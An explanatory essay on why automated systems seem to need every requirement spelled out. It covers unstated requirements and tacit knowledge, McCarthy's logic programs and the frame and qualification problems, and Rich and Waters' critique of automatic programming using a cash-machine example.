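# Why automated systems need every requirement spelled out, and how far common sense removes the need

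## The argument and the kinds of information a request leaves out

People who give someone a task state very little of what they want and leave the rest to the other person's common sense. This usually works. Researchers in artificial intelligence and software engineering have long argued that a machine has no common sense, so someone must spell out in advance everything the task requires, which nobody can ever finish doing. The argument matters to anyone who writes a program, instructs a robot or gives an AI system a task in a single sentence.

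Take the request "empty the dishwasher". Someone who says this to a housemate usually wants all of the following as well, and mentions none of it:

- The washing cycle has finished.
- The dishes go into cupboards and drawers, not onto the floor.
- Nothing breaks.
- The housemate's hands are clean.
- Sharp knives lie so that nobody grabs a blade when reaching into the drawer.
- A bowl that comes out with porridge still on it stays out of the cupboard.
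- The lower rack comes out first, because upturned mugs in the upper rack hold water in their hollow bases and spill it on whatever is below.
- The carbon-steel knife, which should never have gone in, gets a wipe and a little oil before it rusts.
- The blue mug goes on the desk.
- The casserole dish goes by the front door, because it belongs to a neighbour.
- There is no clattering, because the baby is asleep.
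- A glass with a new chip goes into the bin, or perhaps not, if it was a wedding present.

Each line is a requirement, which is something that must be true of the result, or of how it is reached, for the person who asked to accept it. A specification is the written or coded statement of requirements that a machine or a programmer works from. Here the whole specification is three words long, and the twelve lines are unstated requirements, which apply even though the request doesn't mention them. The request is also underspecified, meaning that several results would satisfy its wording but some of them would be unacceptable. For example, a housemate could empty the dishwasher by stacking every plate on the kitchen floor, which would satisfy the wording but not the person who asked.

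Common sense here means the knowledge of everyday objects, people and events that nearly every adult has, together with the ability to apply it unprompted. Someone who puts a dirty bowl in a cupboard, but would say if asked that it does not belong there, lacks common sense because they have the knowledge but did not apply it.

### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs like this:

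1. A person who makes a request leaves most of its requirements unstated.
2. Other people fill in the missing requirements from common sense.
3. A machine acts only on what it was given.
4. So anyone who wants a machine to do the task must state every requirement.
5. The list of requirements has no end.
6. So nobody can state them all, and the machine will sooner or later do something unacceptable.

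The opening premise describes how people talk, so it holds whoever receives the request. The claim that people fill the gaps from common sense is roughly right, but it overstates the role of common sense. People also rely a good deal on looking and asking, and they get some things wrong. A guest emptying the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, opens cupboards to find where the plates go, asks who owns the casserole dish, and still puts a mug in the wrong place.

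A complete set of instructions for a person would be endless too. Plates go in the cupboard, unless the cupboard is full, in which case they go on the shelf above, unless the shelf is loose. Logicians call one version of this the qualification problem, in which the conditions for an action to succeed are too many to list. Charles Rich and Richard Waters made a similar point about software requirements in the 1980s. But housemates empty dishwashers without ever receiving the complete list, so its endlessness shows only that people don't rely on such a list to do the job.

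The remaining premise, that a machine acts only on what it was given, is ambiguous. If "given" covers everything that went into the machine, including any examples it learned from, the premise is true of every machine, but it does not follow that anyone has to state anything. The conclusion that every requirement needs stating follows only if "given" means "stated in the program". In that sense, the premise is true of machines that run on explicit rules. Nearly all machines were of that kind when people first made the argument, so the change in meaning was easy to miss.

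### Four kinds of missing information

The twelve items on the dishwasher list fall into four kinds, according to where a newcomer could learn them. This is a working division, not a standard taxonomy.

About half are everyday facts that nearly any adult could supply: glass breaks, blades cut, and porridge dried on a bowl is dirt. The rusting knife and the water in the mug bases are closer to domain knowledge, which practitioners of a trade take for granted and outsiders do not. A cook knows that carbon steel rusts, but plenty of sensible adults have ruined a good knife because they didn't. A newcomer can pick up the domain knowledge for a kitchen in a week, but in accounting or surgery it takes years, and even a person with excellent common sense can't do the work without it.

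The requirements about the blue mug and the neighbour's casserole dish are private. They depend on the requester's own choices and circumstances, and only the requester, or some record the requester has left, can supply them. Greater intelligence does not help much, because even a very intelligent person who had not been told about the mug would put it in the cupboard with the other mugs.

A request can also leave out choices and exceptions that no one has thought of, and the requester may discover a preference only on seeing the case. When the request was made, even the requester had no answer for the chipped glass, because it had not chipped yet. A housemate who asked beforehand, "Is there anything else I should know?", would not have learned what to do with it.

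Common sense could fully supply only the everyday facts. For the other kinds of information, it can at best lead a machine to suspect that something is missing. A machine with common sense would know to be quiet around a sleeping baby, but only if it knew there was a baby. It might also suspect that an old engraved glass matters to somebody, and ask before throwing it out. If this division is right, a machine with perfect common sense would still not oil the knives and would put the mug in the wrong place, and the usual argument is wrong to blame a lack of common sense alone when several kinds of information are missing. This prediction can be checked against many real systems, from the logic programs of the field's early decades to the coding agents and household robots of 2026.

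### Tacit knowledge, and which jobs computers took

The dishwasher list covers only things that are easy to write down, which people leave out because they don't bother to mention them. People leave out other things, such as how hard to grip a wet wine glass, because they cannot put them into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and what we cannot tell is usually called tacit knowledge. The standard examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face.

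It turns up in factories too. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the MIT economist Michael Piore recalls planning a doctoral thesis around the blueprints he assumed came with new production equipment and governed how a plant ran it. Installation was far more ad hoc. The engineers who had designed a machine, or its vendors, got it running on the shop floor with the plant's craftsmen, then gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand the job in their own way, often altered the equipment to suit, and had great difficulty explaining what they were doing.

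Explanations differ for why people cannot fully put a skill like cycling into words. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that the physics of cycling can in principle be fully explained, but that riders cannot compute fast enough to use the rules as they ride. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects explanations of this sort, on which there is merely too much to write down, and argues that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down at all. The difference matters because better recording tools and faster computers would eventually overcome a problem of quantity, but not one of structure. The weaker view is enough for the argument about specifications, since a programmer cannot supply a complete list of requirements if writing it would take longer than a lifetime. Neither view rules out a machine that learns the skill without anyone writing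 it down, as children learn to ride bicycles.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, brought Polanyi's remark into economics in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, to explain which jobs computers had taken over and which they had not. Autor (2024) writes in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that before AI, a programmer who wanted a robot to ride a bicycle would have had to specify every relevant step, branch and exception. Computers therefore took over the tasks for which somebody could write the rules, which economists call routine tasks. Many of these were in clerical, administrative and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale. The easiest work to specify for a machine was work that managers had already specified for people. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the theorist of factory management, wrote in 1911 that each workman received "in most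 cases complete written instructions" for the next day's task.

The tasks that survived were at both ends of the scale. Doctors and managers exercise judgement that they cannot reduce to rules, and so do cleaners. The Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina reports Autor's example of a hotel room strewn with a guest's belongings. The cleaner has to tell which items are rubbish, which is simple for a person but was beyond any machine working from written rules. Cleaning pays badly because most adults can do it, and they do it so easily that people had overlooked how much judgement it takes.

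The same line also divided tasks within single occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose work looked equally routine forty years ago. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations; their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations and kept the counting and stocking; their wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson use the comparison to make a point about expertise and pay, but it also bears on specification, because the work left in each job was the part nobody had managed to write rules for. That work relied on domain knowledge for the accounting clerks, and for the inventory clerks it was mostly handling ordinary objects.

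### Two ways round the problem

Autor's 2014 paper also described two ways for engineers to get round Polanyi's paradox. One is to simplify the environment until the machine needs very little knowledge. The other is to have the machine learn from examples.

Factory robots are the standard case of simplification. A welding robot on a car line can repeat a fixed path because a fixture, a rigid clamp built for that one part, holds every door panel in the same position to within a fraction of a millimetre. Feeders deliver the parts the same way up. "Do not hit anyone" is as much a requirement here as in a kitchen, but it appears nowhere in the robot's path because a fence keeps people out of the arm's reach. Engineers have built the unstated requirements into the surroundings, one at a time, at considerable cost, and for one product. Similarly, a dishwasher can wash plates without detecting them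 because a person has stood them in a rack that faces the spray.

Without fixtures to hold objects in place, a robot's requirements have to be spelled out again. Robohub's *Why making robots is still hard* (2016) described industrial robots as very successful with specific, pre-defined objects, and handling objects anywhere else as one of the greatest challenges in robotics. It then listed what a robot would have to do to bring someone a glass of water: map the house, understand the request, plan a route to the kitchen and keep correcting it, open the cupboard, pick out a transparent glass, work the tap, stop when the glass is full, and carry it back without spilling. At the time, the necessary components existed only separately, if at all. Even a robot vacuum cleaner, which picks up nothing larger than crumbs, took Dyson 16 years to develop, and in trials children attached little cardboard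 ears in front of its camera, which probably no one had anticipated.

Learning from examples is another way to do without the programmer's list. The system infers the rule from many cases in which people followed it, so nobody has to state it. Autor and Thompson give the example of a medical program built around ten variables. It could adjust the weight of each, but it would never discover that an eleventh also mattered. A modern machine-learning system can find the eleventh in the data, along with others that no doctor had thought to mention.

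In 2014 this second route was still new, and Autor judged that the tasks hardest to automate were those demanding flexibility, judgement and common sense. Piore called the paper's conclusions premature, chiefly because he thinks that dividing jobs into separate tasks loses what holds the work together. Autor's view has since changed considerably. By 2024 he was describing AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", and in 2026 he and Thompson wrote that it "has arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". When they say that AI learns a rule, they mean only that it predicts the rule's consequences accurately, and they take no position on whether that amounts to understanding. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding goes further and argues that language models, the text-trained networks behind today's AI assistants, can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher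 Martin Davies defined.

Translation was long a standard example of work that needs common sense, since a translator has to know that a bat living in a cave is an animal. In an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor said that machines now translate "pretty well" and that medical transcription has more or less disappeared as an occupation.

Autor and Thompson add that computers now know more than they can tell us, a drawback of this success that Autor calls Polanyi's revenge. Someone who writes a specification can reread it to see what it covers, even if it is incomplete. With a trained network, the only way to find out which of the twelve dishwasher requirements it has picked up is to watch what it does.

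Domain knowledge is a harder test than everyday facts because much of it is never written down. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne revisit a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversations in closed groups, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot, or at least do not, get access to such conversations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models were given experts' conversations and wrote down the tacit knowledge used in them. The models' accounts improved later answers more than the experts' own accounts did, and also helped novices learn. The two findings are compatible, because the models in the physicists' case lacked access to the conversations, and there is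 little sign that they could not have used them.

Automation has progressed more slowly in physical work, such as the hotel cleaner's handling of objects, than in work with words, such as translation. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the new AI100 report, part of a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, still lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's) among the field's open grand challenges.

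## The rowboat: a logic program that must know every condition of an action

The usual argument fits early logic programs best, because they acted only on what somebody had stated. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had named artificial intelligence, proposed one called the Advice Taker. He had first presented the idea in December 1958 at a conference in Teddington, near London. Programmers at the time instructed a machine with a long sequence of commands. People instruct each other mostly by describing the situation and adding a command or two, and McCarthy wanted users to improve the Advice Taker the same way, by giving it facts without needing to know much about how it worked or which facts it already had.

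The program would store its facts as sentences in a formal logic and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. His definition covers only how the program uses knowledge, and somebody still has to supply that knowledge.

### The trip to the airport

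In McCarthy's worked example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In English, the premises are roughly these:

- I am at my desk, the desk and the car are at home, and both home and the airport are in the county.
- Anything at a place is also at any larger place that contains it.
- Home is small enough to walk around, and the county has roads to drive on.
- Within a walkable place, I can walk from where I am to anything else there.
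- Within a drivable place, I can drive from where the car is to anywhere else there, if I am at the car.
- Going somewhere results in being there.
- I want to be at the airport.

The program first deduces that the man can walk from the desk to the car, and that he can drive to the airport once he is at the car. It then works out where each trip would leave him and joins the two trips into a plan. After eight steps it reaches the command to walk to the car, and deducing a command makes the program carry it out.

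McCarthy thought that any machine able to find its way around as people do would already have all of these premises in memory except the goal and the man's present location. He deliberately left "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" off the list, because a machine that relied on such sentences would need one for every pair of places in the county, and people clearly don't remember those.

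The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he caricatured its assumption as the belief that a machine can do difficult tasks if its program is "specified with a sufficient degree of carelessness". He objected that a taxi might be cheaper than driving, or that the man might prefer to cancel the flight. The example never mentions the time, although the right plan depends on when the flight leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel also doubted that any program could separate the facts relevant to a problem from all the other facts in the universe.

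McCarthy replied that the example was only meant for studying the kinds of reasoning involved. He argued that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this size, and that adding complexity would be easy once someone had solved them. Bar-Hillel expected the complexity to grow by many orders of magnitude. Three decades later McCarthy (1990), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the Advice Taker was still far from realisable, so Bar-Hillel had better estimated how far away it was. Whether to pay for a taxi also depends partly on the traveller's private requirements, which a program cannot deduce.

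### Oars, rowlocks and bridges

McCarthy's driving rule has no condition about petrol, keys or flat tyres, and adding them leads to the qualification problem. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper, illustrates the problem with a rowboat. If someone is to cross a river in it, the oars and rowlocks (the brackets that hold the oars) must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other, and the boat must not leak. Because the program has to confirm every condition before it can conclude anything, a programmer can add so many that the rule becomes almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still think of another.

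McCarthy used an old puzzle to show another side of the same difficulty. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and if the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The intended solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagined a solver who instead suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. When the puzzle-setter rules it out, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

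The bridge is a wrong answer because people who set and solve puzzles share a convention that the only objects are those the puzzle mentions, plus whatever follows from the puzzle and common knowledge. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out a bridge, and a solver can't deduce the convention from it. Adding the sentence "there is no other way across and nothing can go wrong with the boat" would give the right answer, but McCarthy considered that cheating, since people manage without it.

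Beside a real river, the same assumption is only a reasonable guess, which a traveller would drop on seeing a bridge. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that the solver judges a bridge improbable. People think of the ordinary version of the story first, and usually never think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone estimate their probability.

### How circumscription works

Ordinary logic can't express a guess that new information could overturn. A conclusion that follows from a set of sentences still follows after someone adds more sentences, because the original proof is still valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a program using this logic had proved that the boat would get across, it could not withdraw the conclusion after someone added the fact that the boat leaks.

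Circumscription is McCarthy's method for drawing conclusions that a program can withdraw. The program takes one predicate, meaning a property or a relation, and assumes that it applies only to the things it must apply to, given the facts. With P for the predicate and A for the facts, the rule is:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ (phi) is any property that might replace P. If the facts still hold when Φ replaces P, and everything with Φ also has P, then by the rule nothing else has P. For example, suppose the facts are just that a, b and c are blocks. The property of being a, b or c meets both conditions, so the program concludes that there are no other blocks. If someone adds that d is a block, that property no longer meets the first condition, and the program has to give up the conclusion.

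With the boat, the thing to minimise is trouble. In 1980 McCarthy used a relation for whatever "prevents" an action, and a few years later switched to a predicate for whatever is abnormal. In the later style, a small theory of the boat could have these sentences:

1. If the boat is not abnormal, it gets its passengers across.
2. If the boat leaks, it is abnormal.
3. If an oar is missing, the boat is abnormal.

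In ordinary logic these don't settle whether the boat gets across, since all three could be true of a leaking boat. Circumscription settles it as follows:

- Consider every possible situation in which the three sentences are true. In some of them the boat leaks or lacks an oar, in some it is abnormal for a reason nobody listed, such as a sea monster, and in some nothing is wrong with it.
- Keep only the situations in which the set of abnormal things is as small as possible. These are the ones in which nothing is abnormal.
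- The boat is normal in all the situations that remain, so by sentence 1 it gets across.
- Now add the sentence "the boat leaks". By sentence 2 the boat is abnormal in every situation that fits the facts. Sentence 1 no longer applies, and the program withdraws its conclusion.

Nobody had to edit the original sentences or state that there was no sea monster. Circumscription is a form of default reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion because nothing known counts against it and withdrawing it when something does. Raymond Reiter published another form in 1980, whose rules let a program draw a conclusion as long as that conclusion is consistent with everything else.

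McCarthy acknowledged that the method's conclusions are only as good as the program's search for relevant facts, and that the programmer must supply rules of thumb, specific to each subject, for deciding which predicates to minimise and when to withdraw the results. He also noted that two programmers who describe the same facts with different predicates can reach different conclusions.

### Everything that stays the same

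The rules must also cover what an action leaves unchanged, and the difficulty of stating all of that in logic is called the frame problem. The missionaries puzzle doesn't state that rowing across a river leaves the number of cannibals unchanged. Lifschitz gives a simpler case in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Alice is in a room and Bob is not, and then Bob comes in. A program can deduce that Bob is in the room from a rule that people who enter a room are then in it, but it can't deduce from this rule that Alice is still there.

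The obvious remedy is to write down each thing that an action doesn't change. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, estimate that this takes about 2 × A × F statements, where A is the number of actions and F the number of properties that can change. The factor of 2 covers both properties that stay true and properties that stay false. A small program with 5 actions and 10 properties needs about 100 statements, and one with 100 actions and 200 properties needs about 40,000. Nearly all of them are trivial, such as the statement that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door or uses the phone.

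People now also use the term for the wider difficulty of noticing which facts matter to an action. Papers from 2026 apply it to language models that advise people who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

A default seems ideal for the original problem. The default is that things normally remain as they are, and every effect of an action is an exception. Baral and Gelfond (2005) call this the common-sense law of inertia. McCarthy proposed expressing it with the abnormality predicate. A fact that is true before an event stays true afterwards unless the event is abnormal for that fact, and the program assumes as little abnormality as it can.

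### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this proposal on a very small story. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott were at Yale, and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem, mostly through the longer version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and then shoots a man whom later writers call Fred. There are four axioms:

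1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, and is abnormal for the fact that he is alive.
4. Any fact that is true before an event stays true after it, unless the event is abnormal for that fact.

Everyone expects Fred to die. But two histories fit the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

| | Intended history | Unintended history |
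|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred stops being alive when shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

In circumscription, one history is less abnormal than another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here each history has a different single abnormality, so the program can eliminate neither. It can conclude only what is true in both, so it cannot determine whether Fred is alive or dead at the end of the story.

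The unintended history comes from applying the default backwards. If we assume by default that Fred survives the shot, as he survives most events, then the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so the wait must have unloaded it. No axiom makes waiting unload a gun, but nobody wrote one to rule it out because the default was supposed to do that.

Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers in Reiter's logic and in one that McDermott had helped develop. They concluded that all three logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz notes that they had translated McCarthy's abnormality predicate into Reiter's logic but had not tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem. Their result was therefore narrower than many researchers thought.

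### The repairs

Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz each proposed a repair almost at once. Shoham's program prefers histories in which abnormal things happen as late as possible. The unloading comes before the death, so the program rejects the history with the unloaded gun. Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a programmer could specify which abnormalities to minimise first, and could choose the earlier ones.

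Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with either repair. Circumscription had been attractive because one general rule would give sensible conclusions about any subject. Now someone had to work out the right preference for each kind of problem and then find a formula to express it. Even Shoham's preference doesn't suit every story about a gun, since after several years it would be reasonable to assume that somebody had unloaded it. I think this objection is right about the extra work, although it doesn't make the repairs useless.

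Reiter's own repair, from 1991, did without defaults altogether. The programmer writes one successor-state axiom for each property, which lists everything that can make it true or false. Brachman and Levesque's example is being broken. An object is broken after an action exactly if one of these holds:

- The action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile.
- The action was a bomb exploding next to it.
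- The object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

The words "exactly if" replace the separate statements about phones and doors, because using a phone isn't on the list, so it cannot break or mend anything. The program with 5 actions and 10 properties needs 10 successor-state axioms instead of about 100 statements about what stays the same. It also needs 5 axioms for when each action is possible, and some stating that actions with different names are different actions. Each successor-state axiom stays short as long as few actions affect the property. In the Yale story, a gun is loaded after an action exactly if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action didn't unload it. Waiting doesn't unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired at Fred, and he dies.

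This works only if the programmer's list of causes is complete. If the programmer forgets that freezing can crack a full bottle, the program will prove that a full bottle in the freezer stays whole. The axioms for when an action is possible have the same weakness. In Brachman and Levesque's version, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object isn't too heavy, and the robot is next to it. When those conditions hold, the program will conclude that the robot can pick up the object even if it is glued to the table, the same kind of error as overlooking the missing rowlock. Reiter's axioms solve the frame problem for simple actions but don't solve the qualification problem.

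Actions also have indirect effects, and the difficulty of stating them all is the ramification problem. Rowing a boat across a river moves the passengers, their bags and the sandwiches in the bags. A programmer would rather state only that the boat moves and have the program infer the rest from the rule that things in a boat move with it. According to Lifschitz, Reiter's kind of list is hard to extend to such cases, and this difficulty helped bring defaults back into use.

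Reiter's original default for the frame problem was that a property that holds before an action still holds afterwards, if that is consistent with everything else. In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already handled rules much like it, and fast programs for such rules, called answer set solvers, followed. These rules run only from conditions to conclusions, so a program cannot infer from Fred being alive that the gun was unloaded. By 2001 the default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Its developers described the direct effect of flipping a switch, and the program derived the consequences from rules about the wiring and the rest of the system.

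### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott had meanwhile lost faith in the whole approach. McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published in 1987 with replies from other researchers, attacked the view that researchers can and should write down the knowledge a program needs before they write the program, and that most reasoning is deduction from that knowledge. Reichgelt (1987) pointed out that McDermott had held this view too.

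One of McDermott's examples was deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which takes knowledge of how wire bends, how it fits through holes and what shape keys are. Defenders of logic could answer that a second theory would guide the program's use of these facts. McDermott replied that there is nothing to say about such a theory in general and too much to say in any particular case. He wrote that if researchers had to build one for each problem, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

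Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott had not gone far enough. They compared writing down all the knowledge first to a style of programming that requires getting the specifications right first, and their experience of building expert systems was evidence against both. Much of what experts know is so obvious to them that it never reaches a textbook. It comes out when they watch a program do something stupid and see what knowledge it lacked. Bobrow and Stefik therefore recommended a cycle of writing, testing and correcting. This suits the rowboat well, because almost anyone can recognise an obstacle when it turns up, even though nobody can list them all in advance.

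In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Jon Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on default reasoning, largely agreed with the criticism but not with its pessimism. He argued that a default is a preference for making a certain assumption, so it belongs with an agent's aims as much as with its beliefs. He thought it was still worthwhile to specify a program before writing it, provided the specification covered preferences and plans as well as facts.

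McCarthy (1986) conceded less in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, pointing out that the group at Stanford had already produced two solutions to the shooting problem. McCarthy wrote that the only way to beat the logicians was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise", and that anyone who tried would probably end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models are now strong evidence against that prediction, because they can answer questions about leaking rowboats without anyone having written them axioms about boats.

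### What someone still has to write

Defaults settled part of the original argument. A program can assume that the boat works unless it has information to the contrary, so it can act without a complete list of exceptions, even if that list has no end.

Somebody must still write the defaults and the facts that override them. If the programmer leaves out sentence 2 of the boat example and a user reports that the boat leaks, the program will still conclude that it gets across, because no rule in it makes a leak count as a problem. McCarthy's later example of an obstacle nobody would think of in advance was a fence down the middle of the river. A person who sees the fence knows at once that it is in the way, but a program needs an axiom about fences, or more general axioms about boats and solid objects from which it can deduce this.

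General axioms would cover many obstacles at once, but researchers know how to write them for only some parts of life. The survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* reports that researchers have done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology but know very little about how to represent common sense about biology, social institutions or language. Most of what the rowboat program lacks is everyday facts, so the usual argument that missing common sense is to blame is correct here. From 1984 the Cyc project paid people to write such facts down by hand.

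## The cash machine: why a software requirement is never complete

Automatic programming is the hope that a machine will write a program from a user's brief request. The name is nearly as old as the computer, but its meaning has shifted. Early programmers wrote in the machine's own number codes, until assemblers let them use short words and translated those into numbers. Jackson (2008), in *Automated software engineering*, recalls that some enthusiasts hailed this as automatic programming. The name was next applied to compilers for languages such as Fortran. By the 1980s nobody used it for either, and people hoped instead to automate the remaining work, which was mostly deciding in detail what a program should do.

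In *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992), Charles Rich and Richard Waters expanded an argument they had first published in 1988 against what they called the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming. In that version, a user who knows only about their own field, such as accounting, writes a short description of what they want, and a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program without human help. Rich and Waters had worked for years at MIT on the Programmer's Apprentice, a set of experimental tools to help programmers, and they disagreed with almost every part of this picture.

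### The withdrawal, layer by layer

Their best-known example is the program that controls a cash machine. A withdrawal is easy to describe: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and the machine pays out the money. A programmer who received only that sentence would still have to settle all of this:

- **The screens.** What instructions does the customer see, how does the customer choose between accounts, and what is on the receipt? A complete specification would contain the layout of every screen and printout, or at least some criteria for judging them.
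- **The password.** What does the machine compare it with? If the bank keeps all its passwords in one place, what stops its own staff from misusing them? How fast must the answer come back, and what happens if someone has tampered with the card?
- **The errors.** Customers mistype, machines jam, the bank's central computer goes down and so do the lines to it. A complete specification would list every possible error and exactly how to handle it.
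- **The quality of the program.** It should be reasonably efficient, and its code should be easy to read, easy to change and well documented.
- **The price.** The bank also cares what the program costs and when it will be ready, and both depend on how well the programmer does everything else.

Handling errors can take up most of a program. Suppose that the line to the bank fails after the bank has debited the account but before the machine has counted out the notes. Somebody has to decide whether the customer or the bank goes without the money until the morning. *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Barstow, 1984) describes software that the oilfield company Schlumberger used to calculate how much of a rock's pore space held water and how much held oil or gas, using readings from instruments lowered down a borehole. About a quarter of the calculating code did the central calculation.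 The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result showing the pores to be more than 100% full of water.

People who have plenty of common sense miss such cases too. Jackson describes a satellite-positioning device that the US Army used to direct missiles. A soldier set the target, saw a warning that the battery was low, changed the battery and fired. Changing the battery restarted the device, which then overwrote the target with its own position because it could store only one. The missile killed the soldier and three others. Any of the designers would have agreed that the device must keep the target when its battery is changed, but evidently none of them had thought of those events happening in that order.

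Efficiency is hard to specify for a different reason. The bank could set upper limits on time and memory, but it does not want a program that only just meets them. It wants the programmer to make a reasonable effort at efficiency, and to stop when further gains would not justify the work. Rich and Waters thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to state such trade-offs completely.

Not much of this is everyday knowledge. Any adult knows that the customer will want the card back, and that a machine which pays out 200 pounds should not print a receipt for 20. Protecting passwords from the bank's own staff takes domain knowledge, here of computer security. The bank also has private requirements, such as whether the screens offer Welsh and how much it will pay for a faster answer. Common sense would have supplied most of what the rowboat program lacked, but a programmer with excellent common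 sense and no experience of banks would still build a bad cash machine.

### Who fills the gaps in a company

Companies do get software written from brief requests, and Rich and Waters described how. Suppose that a large company needs a new accounting system. The request passes through four people:

1. A manager, who may know only a little about accounting, notices the need and writes a brief, vague request.
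2. An accounting expert turns the request into a detailed specification in the vocabulary of accounting, which other accountants can check. The expert needs to know little about programming beyond what is feasible.
3. A systems analyst, who knows a good deal about both fields, designs the overall structure of the program and rewrites the specification in the vocabulary of programming.
4. A programmer writes the code. The programmer doesn't need to know much accounting, but the system is unlikely to work if the programmer knows none.

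Somebody who knows nothing about programming never talks directly to somebody who knows nothing about accounting. The cocktail party version removes the two people between them, so they talk directly to each other.

Rich and Waters concluded that a description can be brief only if the hearer knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker. The hearer has to understand the words and fill in whatever the speaker left out. The manager's request can be short because an accountant will read it.

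Barstow gives a good example of what the hearer's knowledge adds. A program has to work out what a rock consists of from the readings of four instruments. The problem comes as seven equations with seven unknowns, so a mathematician would simply solve them. An analyst who interprets such readings for a living knows two things that the equations don't show. The first is that two of the equations are only rough approximations, so the analyst starts by working out the solid part of the rock without them. That leaves too few equations. The second is that silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the two remaining instruments respond to it exactly as they do to solid quartz. The analyst therefore treats the two as one material, which leaves four equations with four unknowns, and separates silt from quartz later by other means.

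### Two features out of three

If brief requests need a hearer who knows the subject, a system that accepted them from anybody about anything would have to be an expert in every subject. Rich and Waters called this superhuman and saw no hint that artificial intelligence was anywhere near it. They argued that a system could communicate directly with end users, be general purpose or be fully automatic, but that no system could yet do all three. They sorted the research of the time by the feature it gave up:

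| Approach | What it gave up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | End users, since only programmers could use it | A very high-level language whose compiler decides how to store the data |
| Narrow-domain | Being general purpose | A tool that produces a data-entry program from a picture of the screen |
| Assistant | Full automation | The Programmer's Apprentice |

One part of the Programmer's Apprentice, the Requirements Apprentice, helped analysts turn an informal description into a formal one. It drew on a collection of standard fragments, including one that described a repository, which holds items and has patrons who use it and staff who manage it. The program had no information specific to libraries.

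In a demonstration, an analyst used the program to specify a database for a university library. The analyst entered that a library is a repository of books and that an ISBN uniquely identifies a book. The analyst then defined one command to remove the book with a given ISBN and another to remove all the books with a given ISBN. The program reported a conflict because the two commands were identical. If an ISBN identifies a single book, the set of all books with that ISBN contains one book.

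The analyst had used "book" both for a title and for a copy on the shelf. Rich and Waters had based the session on a published test case that contained the same confusion. The program then displayed every statement containing the word so that the analyst could choose where to change it to "copy of book". It detected this mistake because two statements gave the same result when they should not have. A missing rule about fines for late books would not have conflicted with anything, so the program could have detected the gap only if one of the stored fragments had a place for fines.

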